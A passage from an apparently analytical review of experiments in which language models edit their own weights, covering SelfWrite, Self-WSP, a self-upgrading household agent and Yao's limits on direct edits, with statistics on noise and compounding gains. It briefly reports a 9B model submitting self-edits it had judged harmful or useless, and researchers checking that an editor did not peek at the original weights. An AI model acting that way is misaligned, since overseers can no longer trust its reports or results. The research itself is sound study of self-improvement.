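| 6 | Logarithm of the decay rate lowered by 0.5 in nine layers | +0.2 | withdrawn |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

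The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be luck. Of the 3,920 answers in session 8, 439 were right only with the edit and 182 were right only without it. Two of ten sessions succeeded, counting two under an earlier version of the protocol that produced no submission.

The check was a poor guide to an edit's quality. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both scored 2.5 points on it, but in the final evaluation one was worth 0.5 points and the other 6.6. Noise explains part of this, since the check's standard error was 1.2 points. The check also used the 4,096-token limit, while the final evaluation used the longer one. A self-editor with only this check could not have told which of the two edits to keep.

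### Faster forgetting

The best edit changed one kind of constant. In a standard attention block, each token can look back at every earlier token. A linear-attention block instead keeps a memory matrix of fixed size and updates it with each new token. In the version this model uses, called Gated DeltaNet, the block first multiplies the memory by a number α between 0 and 1, so that older contents fade. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out, this affects the whole memory, not selected parts of it. The formula, which *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives for a successor to this design, is essentially

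```
α = exp(−c · softplus(x + b)),   where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ)
```

The network computes x from the current token, c is a learned constant, and b is the time-step bias. If c is 1 and x + b is −4, α is about 0.982, and half of the memory's contents fade in about 38 tokens. Raising b by 0.5 lowers α to about 0.971 and shortens that time to about 23 tokens.

According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that made the model, 48 of its 64 layers use linear attention, and each of those layers has 48 value heads (parallel units that each keep a memory). *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) describes one such bias per head, so the edit probably changed about 2,300 numbers out of 27 billion. It altered three quarters of the layers at once, and the network improved.

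The model's explanation was that faster forgetting keeps long reasoning from getting stuck. This is plausible, because a model in a loop is influenced by its own repeated text, but the improvement in accuracy doesn't prove it. The edit also didn't require much insight into the network's internals, since someone with a list of the model's constants could probably have found it by trying a few values of each.

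### More finished answers

Both successful edits made the model run out of tokens less often. Dividing its accuracy by the share of answers it finished shows how much of the gains came from finishing more answers. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Finished | Correct | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 66.4 | 57.2 | 86.1 |
| Session 2 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 86.1 |
| Session 8 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 86.3 |

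The edited model finished more answers, but the finished answers were no more accurate than before. This is still useful, since the newly finished problems were presumably harder than average and the model did about as well on them as on the rest. But the unedited model could probably have solved many of them with a higher token limit, though this would have used more computation per answer.

Breaking loops can't explain the whole gain. Only 5.6% of the unedited model's answers were loops by the study's definition, while session 8's edit cut the share of unfinished answers by 7.5 points. The edit must also have shortened some reasoning that wasn't repeating. Breaking a loop doesn't guarantee a finished answer. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication of Astra's edit with Claude as the editor, found that making the small Qwen model's choice of words more random broke up exact repetition,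 but the model then rambled until it reached the limit. Fan and colleagues evaluated their edits at a single level of randomness, so a different setting might have given the unedited model some of the same gain.

### Why the gains do not compound

Every session started from the original weights, so sessions 1, 2 and 8 were separate attempts at the same job. Their accuracies were 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, and Fan and colleagues can therefore write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises". But three different results in random order have a one in six chance of being in increasing order. If session 8 had come first, replacing its edit with either of the others would have lowered the accuracy.

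In an earlier version of their abstract, Fan and colleagues described each edit as "replacing the last". They later changed this to "improving on the last", which is easy to misread as meaning that the edits accumulate. Their experiment can't show whether the edits from sessions 2 and 8 would work together. Zhang and Li did accumulate edits, merging each accepted one into the model before it looked for the next.

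### A fault with a known location

When a model fails to improve itself, it may have edited badly, or there may have been no good edit to find. To tell these apart, Fan and colleagues created a fault that they knew a weight edit could fix. They overwrote eight of the 5,120 rows in layer 30's MLP output matrix with random noise.

Only very strong noise broke the model. On 24 easy problems, the undamaged model got 69.8% of its answers right. Noise with 20 times the normal spread of the matrix's weights left accuracy at 70.8%, and noise with 60 times the spread lowered it only to 66.7%. At 200 times, the model got nothing right, and the researchers used this level.

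The editor ran on undamaged weights, so it could reason normally, but every weight and answer it examined came from the damaged copy. The researchers told the editor only that some values were corrupt, as they might be after a memory fault. Nothing prevented the editor's code from opening other files, so the researchers checked all 573 code runs in the first protocol's sessions. None had read the original weights or the record of the damage.

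The model's first guess, based on the growth of the copy's hidden states from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last, was that the fault was in the earliest layers. When its edits there didn't help, it compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the matrix's median weight, ignoring signs. In layer 30, the largest was 1,397 times the median, while no other matrix had a ratio above about 162.

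It then wrote a rule that caps extreme weights. If m is the median size of the weights in a matrix, the rule is

```
w′ = w                 if |w| ≤ 15m
w′ = 15m × sign(w)     otherwise
```

In the damaged matrix, 15m was 0.108, so a weight of 0.05 stayed the same and a weight of −4 became −0.108. The model had concluded that the damage was widespread, so it applied the rule to this matrix and 19 others in layers 0 to 10.

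On 200 held-out problems, the repair raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Fan and colleagues then tested the parts of the repair separately. When they capped only the matrix in layer 30, accuracy reached 55.0%. When they capped only the other 19 matrices, the copy solved one problem. The model had found the fault and a nearly complete fix, but its edits to healthy matrices lowered accuracy by 22 points.

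This is probably because some unusually large weights are essential, as the experiments on super weights showed. The repair changed 158,399 weights, at least 19,000 of which had not been damaged. One more paired test, with layer 30 alone, would probably have exposed the mistake, and the model still had eight passes left when the session ended.

### Working again without the original weights

The repair shrank the eight damaged rows, but their values remained unrelated to the original ones. The norm of the rows was 3.85 in the original model, 825 after the damage and 39.7 after the repair. They still contained noise, but less than the 20-fold noise that had done no harm. The network could evidently work without the information in those rows, as long as their values weren't large enough to overwhelm everything else.

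Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, use a column of two weights, (1, 2), to illustrate the difference between subtracting damage and removing everything in the damaged direction. Damage adds (3, 0), which changes the column to (4, 2). Subtracting the damage restores (1, 2), while removing everything in the damaged direction leaves (0, 2). Either may be enough to make the network behave properly again.

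They also tested whether such repairs need a language model's judgement. They damaged five small models, the largest with half a billion weights, and let either a language model or a fixed script choose from the same set of repair operations. For a fault that affected both attention and MLP weights, the language model and the script each raised average accuracy on a word-completion task from 24.89% to 71.25%. A script that looked for the most extreme ratio of largest to median weight would also have found the fault in layer 30, but the 27B model came up with the idea of computing that ratio without anyone suggesting it.

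The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on written mathematics problems. Fan and colleagues tested all three versions on 100 problems from each of six image benchmarks. The damaged copy solved 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%. On a test of clicking the right part of a screen, the repair raised the copy's score from 0 to 89 out of 100, compared with 93 for the undamaged model. All these tasks depended on the same broken matrix, so fixing it was bound to help with most of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an edit that improves an undamaged model's mathematics would also improve its work with images.

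### Four sizes of the same model

The smaller models failed at both tasks. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out problems under the first protocol. The last column gives the damaged copy's accuracy after the session, followed by the undamaged model's accuracy.

| Model | Failed code runs (%) | Paired tests | Decision on own weights | Accuracy before and after | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
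| 2B | 90 | 0 | no edit | – | 0 / 9.0 |
| 4B | 12 | 17 | withdrew | – | 0 / 41.0 |
| 9B | 37 | 18 | submitted | 47.5 → 0 | 0 / 47.5 |
| 27B, long answers | 25 | 5 | withdrew | – | 33.0 / 58.5 |
| 27B, short answers | 12 | 15 | submitted | 57.2 → 58.3 | (same session) |

The 2B model could rarely write working code, and once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model tested its edits 17 times. In every test, the edited version solved no problems, while the unedited version solved 40% to 50%. The model kept adding edits anyway, then withdrew them all at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it had already failed, so the tests could not detect a loss of accuracy. It concluded that its changes had either done harm or had no effect, but submitted them anyway. After the edits, it could no longer solve any held-out problems.

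Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself "emerges with scale". The evidence is suggestive but thin. They report one complete session per job for each smaller model, but ten sessions for the 27B model on its own weights, nine of them with tests that used fewer resources. In its one session with the same token limit as the smaller models, the 27B model also withdrew its edit. Under the second protocol, it found a clearly useful edit in only a quarter of its sessions. A smaller model with the same success rate would have a three-in-four chance of finding no such edit in a single session.

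The repair task is a fairer comparison because every size had one session under the same rules. Only the largest model improved its copy. How the smaller models failed also matters, since a model that wrecks itself does worse than one that finds nothing. But all four models belong to one family, and the 2B model struggled mostly with writing code, which would have spoiled its results on any task of this kind. Size alone also doesn't seem to make edits precise. Marasini and colleagues tested other models and concluded that they still could not patch large language models without serious collateral damage. The 27B model's 19 needless edits are consistent with that conclusion.

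Fan and colleagues think that larger models run better experiments around the edit but don't make better edits. Their logs support this. The 4B model flagged its linear-attention layers as suspect early on, the same layers that the 27B model's best edit changed. That edit added 0.5 to a bias, which takes a line or two of code that the 4B model could have written. During the repair, the 9B model's code printed a number that was eight times as high for the damaged matrix as for any other, but the model's responses didn't mention it.

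If this is right, software outside the model could supply some of the missing ability. A program that rejected any edit failing a paired test on a fair sample of problems would have stopped the 9B model from submitting its edit. Tests that take less compute should help too. The 27B model ran three times as many tests when its answers were shorter, and its most serious mistake in the repair came from not running a test.

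## Five generations of a model editing itself

The sessions in the previous section all started from the original weights, so no edit built on another. In SelfWrite, the system that Zhang and Li tested, each accepted edit becomes part of the model, and the edited model writes the next edit. SelfWrite is the closest anyone has come to recursive self-improvement by direct weight edits.

### The SelfWrite loop

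Zhang and Li used Qwen3.8-27B, a successor to the 27-billion-weight model in the previous section. They took two separate sets of 500 problems from a public mathematics collection: a selection set, used to decide whether to keep an edit, and a held-out set.

In each generation, the current model first answers 500 fresh practice problems, four times each. It then writes one edit in each of eight separate sessions. Each session allows up to 30 rounds of running Python code. The model can read its own right and wrong answers, including the reasoning, compare the hidden states behind them, and inspect its weights. The instructions suggest finding the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones and removing it with a rank-one edit. None of the tools computes a gradient.

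An edit can combine at most 64 rank-one changes per matrix, and the norm of the change can't exceed 10% of the matrix's norm. During a session, the model can only check whether an edit makes the correct answers to practice problems more probable; it can't have the edited model solve problems. Afterwards, the software grades all eight edits on the selection set, with four answers per problem, and merges the one with the largest gain over the current model. If no edit beats the current model, it stays unchanged.

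Later editors never receive the selection problems, but they do receive the gain from every earlier edit and the programs that produced the best ones. A later generation therefore has better information about earlier edits as well as different weights.

### What the model gained

| Generation | Gain on the selection set (points) | Extra correct answers out of 2,000 | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
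| Start | – | – | 73.95 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 24 | 75.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10 | 75.65 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 75.75 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 14 | 76.45 |
| 5 | 0 | no edit kept | 76.45 |

The total gain was 2.50 points on the selection set and 1.45 points on the held-out problems, where accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The share of held-out problems that the model solved at least once in four tries rose from 82.6% to 84.8%. Zhang and Li point out that the edited model solved problems the original had missed in all four tries, but the original would probably solve some of these too if it tried again.

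Four merged edits did not make the model worse at mathematics. This is mild evidence against the view that networks are too fragile for successive edits, although Zhang and Li tested only mathematics.

### How much of the gain is luck

The best of several scores is usually a lucky one, an effect known as the winner's curse. If all eight edits in a generation were useless and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still score about 1.42 standard errors above zero on average, because that is the average maximum of eight independent draws from a standard bell curve.

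To turn this into points, we need to know how much an edit's effect varies from problem to problem. Zhang and Li's software computed a 95% interval for every edit and showed it to later editors, but their paper doesn't print the intervals. As an illustration, suppose the gains on single problems have a standard deviation of 0.2, where 1 would mean going from no correct answers to all four correct. Then

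```
standard error = 0.2 / √500 ≈ 0.9 points
expected best of eight ≈ 1.42 × 0.9 ≈ 1.3 points
```

The assumption is realistic. In the previous section, a check on 256 problems had a standard error of 1.2 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.19.

The eight errors are not fully independent, however. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) explains that every candidate is compared with the same score for the current model, so if that score was unluckily low, all the candidates look good. In the paper's experiments, in which language models rewrote their own instructions, about half of the error variance was shared in this way. If the share is the same here, the expected apparent gain from the best of eight useless edits falls to about 0.9 points. The first generation gained 1.20 points and the others less, so no single generation's gain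 is clearly distinguishable from noise.

The total effect of luck over a run depends on whether it carries over from one model to the next. If every version's score is an independent draw, the final score is the highest of 41, one for the original and 40 for the edits. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives a formula for this case, in which the expected false gain depends on the number of candidates scored, not the number of rounds. With the illustrative figures, that gain is about 1.4 points. But if an edit happens to suit these 500 problems, that advantage stays in the weights and later edits can add to it. Luck could then contribute nearly a point in every generation, more than enough to explain the total of 2.50.

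The gain on the held-out problems is better evidence. It was 1.45 points, or about 1.6 standard errors under the same assumption. If the edits did nothing, a gain at least this large would occur about 5% of the time. The edits probably helped a little, but one run with a test of this size isn't enough to establish that. The collection had 14,738 usable problems, and reserving 5,000 of them for the final test would have reduced the standard error to about 0.3 points.

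Hu and Tang found that selection sets of only 16 questions greatly exaggerated progress. Their loops' final scores on those questions were 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy, compared with 1 to 5 points for sets of 256 questions. SelfWrite's gap of about one point between the two gains is roughly what one would expect with 500 problems.

Luck may also help explain why SelfWrite's gains shrank. If a model won partly by luck, later candidates had to beat an inflated score. Zhang and Li graded every version on the same problems with the same random seed, so some of this luck probably persisted. The fall from 1.20 points to zero may therefore exaggerate how quickly useful edits ran out.

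### Testing the editor

Zhang and Li conclude that "the edited model keeps writing useful edits". To be fully recursive, the process would also have to make the model better at editing, and their experiment lacks the controls to test this.

Zhang and Li's experiment lacks two controls. Putting eight random edits of the same rank and size through the selection in each generation would have measured the effect of luck directly and tested whether the model's reasoning contributed anything. Having the original model write every edit, with the same notes from earlier generations, and comparing the results with SelfWrite would have tested whether it matters that the edited model writes the next generation's edits.

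The gains alone are not enough to answer that question, because the editor and the model it edits change together. Chen and colleagues describe two systems, A and B, that have the same score. Any editor can raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early editor works on A and a later one on B, the later editor looks far better although both are equally good. Conversely, SelfWrite's gains could have shrunk even while its editor was getting better, if the remaining improvements were harder to find.

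Chen and colleagues recommend comparing editors directly, as described in the first section, and call this a swap test. For SelfWrite, the test would give the original and final models the same weights to edit, the same notes and eight sessions each, then compare the results on held-out problems. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, all posted before SelfWrite, that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four had made this kind of comparison, testing earlier and later procedures from identical starting points with equal budgets.

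A swap test can also be inconclusive. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports one that compared how well two agents improved the code of the same starting agent. One had been written by people, and the other had come out of 50 steps of self-improvement. With three runs for each, the results varied too much to show which was better, though the self-improved agent was not obviously worse.

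*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a similar standard for a single step of recursion. The new system must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor, or a larger one with the same resources. In SelfWrite, every generation had the same number of sessions, and no later generation matched the first. By this standard, there is no sign that the edited model became a better editor, though noise and harder remaining problems could have hidden an improvement.

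### A small model with a fixed budget

*Self-WSP* includes both controls that SelfWrite lacks. In it, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small looping model that Astra edited, edits itself. A model this small doesn't reliably follow output formats, so the software gives it a form to fill in. The model picks one or two blocks of weights from a catalogue of 318, sees some statistics and sample values from them, and enters a change, such as multiplying the first 16 values by −0.5. Each round allows a fixed number of valid edits. An edit stays if the edited model answers enough additional practice questions correctly, and the edited model then proposes the next edit.

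The best runs, out of 24 on each benchmark, made large gains. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 11.8% to 61.0%, and a model that differed from the original in only 16 numbers scored 24.2% on MATH-500, up from 7.0%. The six runs per benchmark that the researchers had picked in advance gained less on average, 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

The model showed little understanding of its edit. To produce the 61.0% version, it read the average of one block, −1.979, then multiplied part of another block by that number and added the result to the first. Its stated aim was to undo an earlier multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied by the number again. The addition changed the logarithms of the decay rates in the first layer, so for the same input, that layer's memory faded about seven times more slowly. The 27B model's best edit in the previous section had made memory fade faster.

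The order of the catalogue also largely determined where the model edited. When the researchers listed the blocks by layer, 62% of valid edits went to layer 0, which came first. When they shuffled the list, layer 0 received 2.9%, and the best GSM8K score was 31.9%. The shuffled runs also had smaller practice sets and a smaller budget, so the order may not explain the whole difference in scores. But if the model had found a fault in layer 0 by reading the weights, it should have found it in the shuffled list too.

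Random search did as well as the model on GSM8K. A program that made random edits, with the same budget and selection rules as the shuffled runs, reached 32.8% on that benchmark. On MATH-500 it found no improvement, while self-editing reached 17.3%. Random search reached 13.6% on MATH-500 when given about 70% more budget. The model's proposals were therefore somewhat better than chance, at least on MATH-500, the harder benchmark.

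Even single random edits sometimes helped. The researchers tried 352 on each benchmark, and the best raised GSM8K accuracy to 22.3%. A second, simpler edit that Astra had published, which set 256 columns of one attention matrix to zero, scored 22.0% in the same evaluation. Nearly any edit that interrupts the small model's loops can raise its score, so success on this model is weak evidence of an editor's skill.

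In the fixed-editor control, the original model proposed all the edits, and only the copy that solved problems changed. On average, these runs went about as well as those in which the edited model proposed the next edits, so the edits did not noticeably improve the model's ability to propose more. There was little reason to expect them to, because the successful edits mostly helped the model finish its step-by-step thinking, which was turned on when it solved problems but off when it proposed edits. A model that used the same kind of reasoning for both tasks might benefit more.

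Further rounds helped some runs and not others. The best MATH-500 model reached 32.2% after 12 additional rounds. Among three runs the researchers had picked in advance, eight more rounds raised one score by three points, left one unchanged and lowered the third from 28.4% to 23.4%. Across all 12 MATH runs of that length, the edits the software kept based on practice scores made no difference to validation accuracy on average, because their harm roughly offset their benefit.

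### An agent that edits itself between tasks

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) moved self-editing from mathematics to household chores in a text-based simulation. An agent running on Qwen3.5-27B had to complete tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet, giving one command at a time for up to 50 steps. Between stretches of work, in sessions called nights, it could examine its record and edit its weights. Kept edits remained in place on later nights, so the agent also used the edited weights when reasoning about what to edit next.

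The agent often deliberated so long that its reply hit a limit of 512 tokens before it gave a command, which wasted the step. On the second night, it looked for a direction in its hidden states that separated concise replies from cut-off ones. It tried removing this direction in an early layer, but the replies seemed to get longer, so it reversed the edit in the same place and made it stronger. The final version multiplies one layer's output along that direction by eleven.

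This gain is much better established than SelfWrite's. The researchers ran each held-out task 48 times with both versions of the agent, and the share of attempts completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2% (95% interval for the gain, 1.9 to 5.2 points). Wasted steps fell by 6.4 percentage points. Before the agent decided to keep the edit, a check on 256 unused practice tasks had predicted a fall of 6.3 points. The check was accurate because those tasks, unlike SelfWrite's selection set, had not been used to choose among candidates. As with the edits for mathematics, the agent gained mostly by finishing its reasoning in time.

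The edited agent then spent two more nights looking for improvements. On the third night, it ran 14 paired tests of new edits. None showed a clear improvement, and two showed a clear decline. On the fourth, it found an edit that seemed to help on practice tasks, but withdrew it after a check on unused tasks showed no gain.

Fan and colleagues call the loop "recursive self-improvement by construction". The edited agent did take over as the editor, but it kept no edits in two nights. The original agent had kept one in two nights, and this is too few nights to tell which was the better editor. The researchers also required larger tests from the second night on, so the nights were not equally difficult. The edited agent wasted about three fewer steps per episode than the original. Its lead grows with every episode in their results only because they add up this steady saving over 48 episodes.

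### When gains would compound

The first section gave g/(1 − r) as the limit on the total gain when the first edit gains g points and each later one gains r times as much as the one before, with r below 1. The limit follows from subtracting r times the total from the total:

```
S      = g + gr + gr² + gr³ + …
rS     =     gr + gr² + gr³ + …
S − rS = g,   so   S = g / (1 − r)
```

SelfWrite's gains are too noisy to follow a geometric series, but a series with the same first gain and the same five-round total would have an r of about 0.54. That series has a limit of 2.6 points, so all the generations after the fifth would add only about 0.1 in total. With the same first gain and an r of 0.9, the limit would be 12 points. A small difference in how quickly gains shrink therefore matters more than the size of the first gain, and five noisy generations are not enough to estimate r well.

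Whether gains shrink depends on two opposing effects. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models them for AI research as a whole and combines them in one ratio:

```
R = χa / σ
```

Here a is how strongly an increase in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that carries over to the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if R is below 1, it fades. Fast progress does not show that R is above 1, since a large research effort can also produce it. For self-editing, a would be how much better a model gets at editing when it gets better at its other tasks. *Self-WSP* found no clear effect of this kind, and the studies of SelfWrite and the household agent did not measure it.

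Even if an edit improves the editor, the gains may not compound. Suppose a network has faults worth four points that direct edits can fix, and the editor fixes half of what remains in each round. The gains are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, adding up to four points. Now suppose the first edit improves the editor, which then fixes three quarters of what remains in each later round. The gains become 2, 1.5, about 0.4 and so on, which approach the same total in fewer rounds. To keep improving, the network would also need edits that create new abilities or make more faults fixable.

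Other self-improving systems tend to make most of their progress at the start. When Hu and Tang had a 4-billion-weight Qwen model rewrite its own instructions, starting from a single sentence, the first round produced about as much improvement as all 20 rounds together. *CoEvoBench* (2026), which tests language models on improving AI agents over many rounds, found that the first new version usually accounted for most of the gain. In its longer runs, only two later versions set a new best, and both came from changing the software around the model and then retraining the model to suit it.

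## What direct edits cannot add, and how training compares

Most of the edits in the last three sections helped a model finish its reasoning, so they drew on abilities it already had. Recursive self-improvement would eventually need edits that add new abilities. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) proves two limits on common kinds of direct edit and compares such edits with training.

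### A fixed program as the editor

Yao replaced the language model that chooses the edits with a fixed program. The program checks the weights for outliers, runs the network on healthy and faulty examples, and then chooses among four kinds of edit:

- cap extreme weights
- remove a direction that separates faulty examples from healthy ones
- rescale a layer's inputs so that their spread matches that of ordinary data
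- recalculate the last layer from labelled examples with a closed-form formula.

It keeps an edit only if a paired test shows a gain and the network does about as well as before on a separate set of examples.

To test the program's choices, Yao damaged DINOv2-Base, a vision model with 87 million weights, in six ways, three times each. Qwen3.8-27B, the model that edited itself in SelfWrite, had the same four tools as the program, so it could not fail by writing bad code. It chose the right edit or pair of edits in 6 of the 18 trials (33.3%), while the program did so in 15 (83.3%). The language model recognised extreme weights every time but missed most other faults. For example, after Yao deleted 65% of the weights in every layer, the language model left accuracy at 4%, while the program raised it to 51%.

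The comparison's setup favours the program, because the four tools closely match the planted faults and Yao knew both when writing the program's rules. The comparison shows that an editor doesn't need a language model once someone has sorted the likely faults into types. Yao accepts that frontier models may still help with problems outside the four types.

The program's repairs were also not always better. In another test, the 27B model had to write its own code to repair flipped bits in DINOv2. It succeeded in three of five attempts and took about two minutes. The program succeeded in all five and took one second, but it restored accuracy only to 81.5%, just enough to count as a success. The language model's three successes averaged about 97%, almost the accuracy of the undamaged network, assuming its failed attempts left the network unchanged.

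### When removing a direction is safe

Suppose an editor has found a direction u in the hidden states that marks a fault. Yao's edit replaces each state's component along u with the average for healthy states. If healthy states have components of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 and a faulty one has 9, the edit sets all four to 3, which changes the faulty component by 6 and the healthy ones by at most 0.1. But if the healthy components are 0, 3 and 6, setting them all to 3 erases differences that later layers may depend on.

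For a healthy state h with average μ, the edit adds −uuᵀ(h − μ). The average squared length of this change is v = uᵀΣu, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the healthy states, so v is their variance along u. Let T be their total variance in all directions, and let L limit how quickly the slope of the loss, the network's measure of error, can change. Yao's entanglement bound is

```
average rise in loss  ≤  Lv/2 + L√(Tv)
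```

The first term comes from the curvature of the loss and the second from its slope, which can differ between h and μ by up to L times the distance between them. If the slope were the same for every healthy state, its effect would average out to zero, because the edit doesn't change the average state.

If T is 100 and v is 1, the bound is 10.5L. If v is 0.01, the bound is about L, so reducing the variance a hundredfold makes the bound about ten times smaller. Removing only a share α of the direction multiplies the first term by α² and the second by α, which is one reason small edits are safer. The plain rank-one formula from the first section does not restore the average, so it can also shift every healthy state by a fixed amount, which the bound does not include.

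The bound is better at identifying risky edits than at predicting how much they will raise the loss. Across 84 edits to DINOv2, a risk score based on the bound correlated at about 0.5 with the actual rise in loss. The score was high in late layers where removing a direction lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 11.3 points. In two early layers with much lower scores, accuracy rose by 2.0 and 0.5 points.

One of Yao's edits, to the language model DeepSeek-R1-0528-8B, shows how much the choice of direction matters. The model writes a special token when it stops reasoning and starts its answer, and one row of its last matrix determines how likely that token is. Yao used eight practice math answers to calculate a direction that responds to long, repetitive reasoning, then added it to this row. The table shows percent accuracy with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

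| How the direction was chosen | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Python programs (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12.5 | 33.5 |
| Difference between average states | 0 | – |
| Adjusted for variance | 88.3 | 25.6 |
| Adjusted for variance, with ordinary states protected | 85.2 | 84.2 |

Adjusting for variance means finding a direction d with a large (dᵀΔ)²/(dᵀΣd), where Δ is the difference between the average repetitive state and the average ordinary one. The denominator is the variance along d, the same quantity as in the bound. To protect ordinary states, Yao also required d to be perpendicular to both the average state early in the reasoning and the average state after the reasoning ends. The edit that did best on mathematics made the model worse at programming, which testing only on mathematics would have missed.

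Even the best version of the edit mainly saved tokens. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the edited model scored 88.9% on GSM8K, below the unedited model's 91.5%. On the harder MATH-500, it scored 66.2%, up from 60.0% without the edit. Software that left the weights unchanged and ended the reasoning shortly before the limit raised the score to 80.2%, but used more than twice as many tokens as the edit.

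### Are neurons less mixed than they looked?

Safe edits are easier to find if a network represents its concepts separately. Many researchers had come to believe that language models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, the intermediate numbers in the MLP blocks. If so, editing a neuron's column of the output matrix would affect all the concepts that share the neuron.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that this problem is smaller than it seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle mixed concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further. It treats each neuron's positive and negative values as separate cases, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these cases have one main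 job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still matter.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what they add to the hidden state. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. But the same concept can serve unrelated purposes. One neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Removing that neuron to correct a fact about one could damage what the model knows about the other.

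*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. An editor of a larger model therefore has many more active neurons to consider, even if each one is easy to describe.

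These findings make it easier to choose an edit, but they don't make the edit safe. A neuron with one clear function can still be active on ordinary text, and the entanglement bound depends on how much healthy states vary, whether or not anyone can interpret that variation. The most useful neurons to edit are active during a fault and mostly inactive otherwise, and Barry used a linear program to look for such neurons. Interpretable neurons may also provide edit directions without any comparison of good and bad answers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), vectors taken directly from single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

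### What a layer's inputs do not carry

Yao's other limit concerns an editor who changes one linear layer and leaves everything before it alone. Suppose the layer receives a single number, which is 1, 2 and 3 in three examples, and the editor wants it to produce 1, 0 and 1. The layer can only compute wx + b. The best choice is w = 0 and b = 2/3, which gives errors of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3 and a total squared error of

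```
1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 2/3
```

No other choice of w and b does better. The layer's output always changes by the same amount from x = 1 to x = 2 as from x = 2 to x = 3, while the targets go down and then up. If an earlier layer also supplied the distance of x from 2, which is 1, 0 and 1 for the three inputs, the editor could copy that number.

In general, let X hold the layer's inputs, one example per row, with an extra column of ones for the bias, and let Y hold the targets. If Π is the matrix that projects onto every output the columns of X can produce, the smallest possible squared error is

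```
‖(I − Π)Y‖²
```

Yao calls this the frozen-span barrier. It applies no matter how the editor finds the new weights, so training only that layer would have the same limit.

Yao tested it on images with three separate patches. Each patch was one of two kinds, and the label depended on whether the number of patches of one kind was odd or even. ResNet-18, a vision network that looks at small regions and then averages the results, never combined the patches in a way its last layer could use. Recalculating that layer left accuracy at 49.1%, no better than guessing, while training the whole network raised it to 100%. The same edit to ViT-Small gave 100% accuracy because its attention blocks had already combined the patches.

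Something similar may explain why Astra could barely improve the small Gemma model's mathematics. In Yao's tests on Qwen3-8B, a last-layer edit also failed to teach the model about 16 invented entities. The edited model answered none of the reworded questions about them correctly, while a version given low-rank training answered 43.8% correctly.

However, this barrier limits only the output of the edited layer, which later layers can transform further. In the example with inputs 1, 2 and 3, the editor could choose w = 1 and b = −2, which gives −1, 0 and 1. If the next layer happened to take absolute values, the network would produce the wanted 1, 0 and 1. A language model also takes its own earlier tokens as input, so an edit that changes one word changes the inputs to every layer from then on. The barrier is a strict limit on the whole network only for a single step through the last layer.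 In other cases, an edit can make new use of computations the network already performs, but the editor has to find suitable ones.

### The cost of changing several layers

An editor can get around the frozen-span barrier by also changing earlier layers, but the changes must fit together because each layer depends on the previous layer's output. Training coordinates these changes by propagating errors back through the whole network. Yao tried a closed-form edit to an earlier layer of ResNet-18, using a rough substitute for the propagated error, and accuracy on the patch test stayed at 49.7%.

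MeZO, a method that needs only forward passes, moves all the weights a little in a random direction, measures how the loss changes, and takes a step based on the result. If g is the gradient and z is a random direction with d independent entries drawn from a standard bell curve, each measurement gives the estimate

```
ĝ = (g·z) z,   with average g and average squared length (d + 2)‖g‖²
```

With a billion weights, a typical estimate is about 30,000 times as long as the gradient, and nearly all of it is noise. Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient would take about a billion measurements. Useful progress usually needs far fewer, especially if only a few directions matter for the task, as Gan and Isola suggested. But in Yao's patch test, MeZO did no better than guessing with either network.

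Reasoning could in principle replace this search. Astra coordinated several layers when it wrote small game-playing networks from zero, but it knew a program to copy. Yao also mentions WeightCode, in which language models write weight-editing programs meant to install new capabilities. The successful self-edits in the previous two sections did not need coordination across layers because they changed the strength or direction of signals the models already had.

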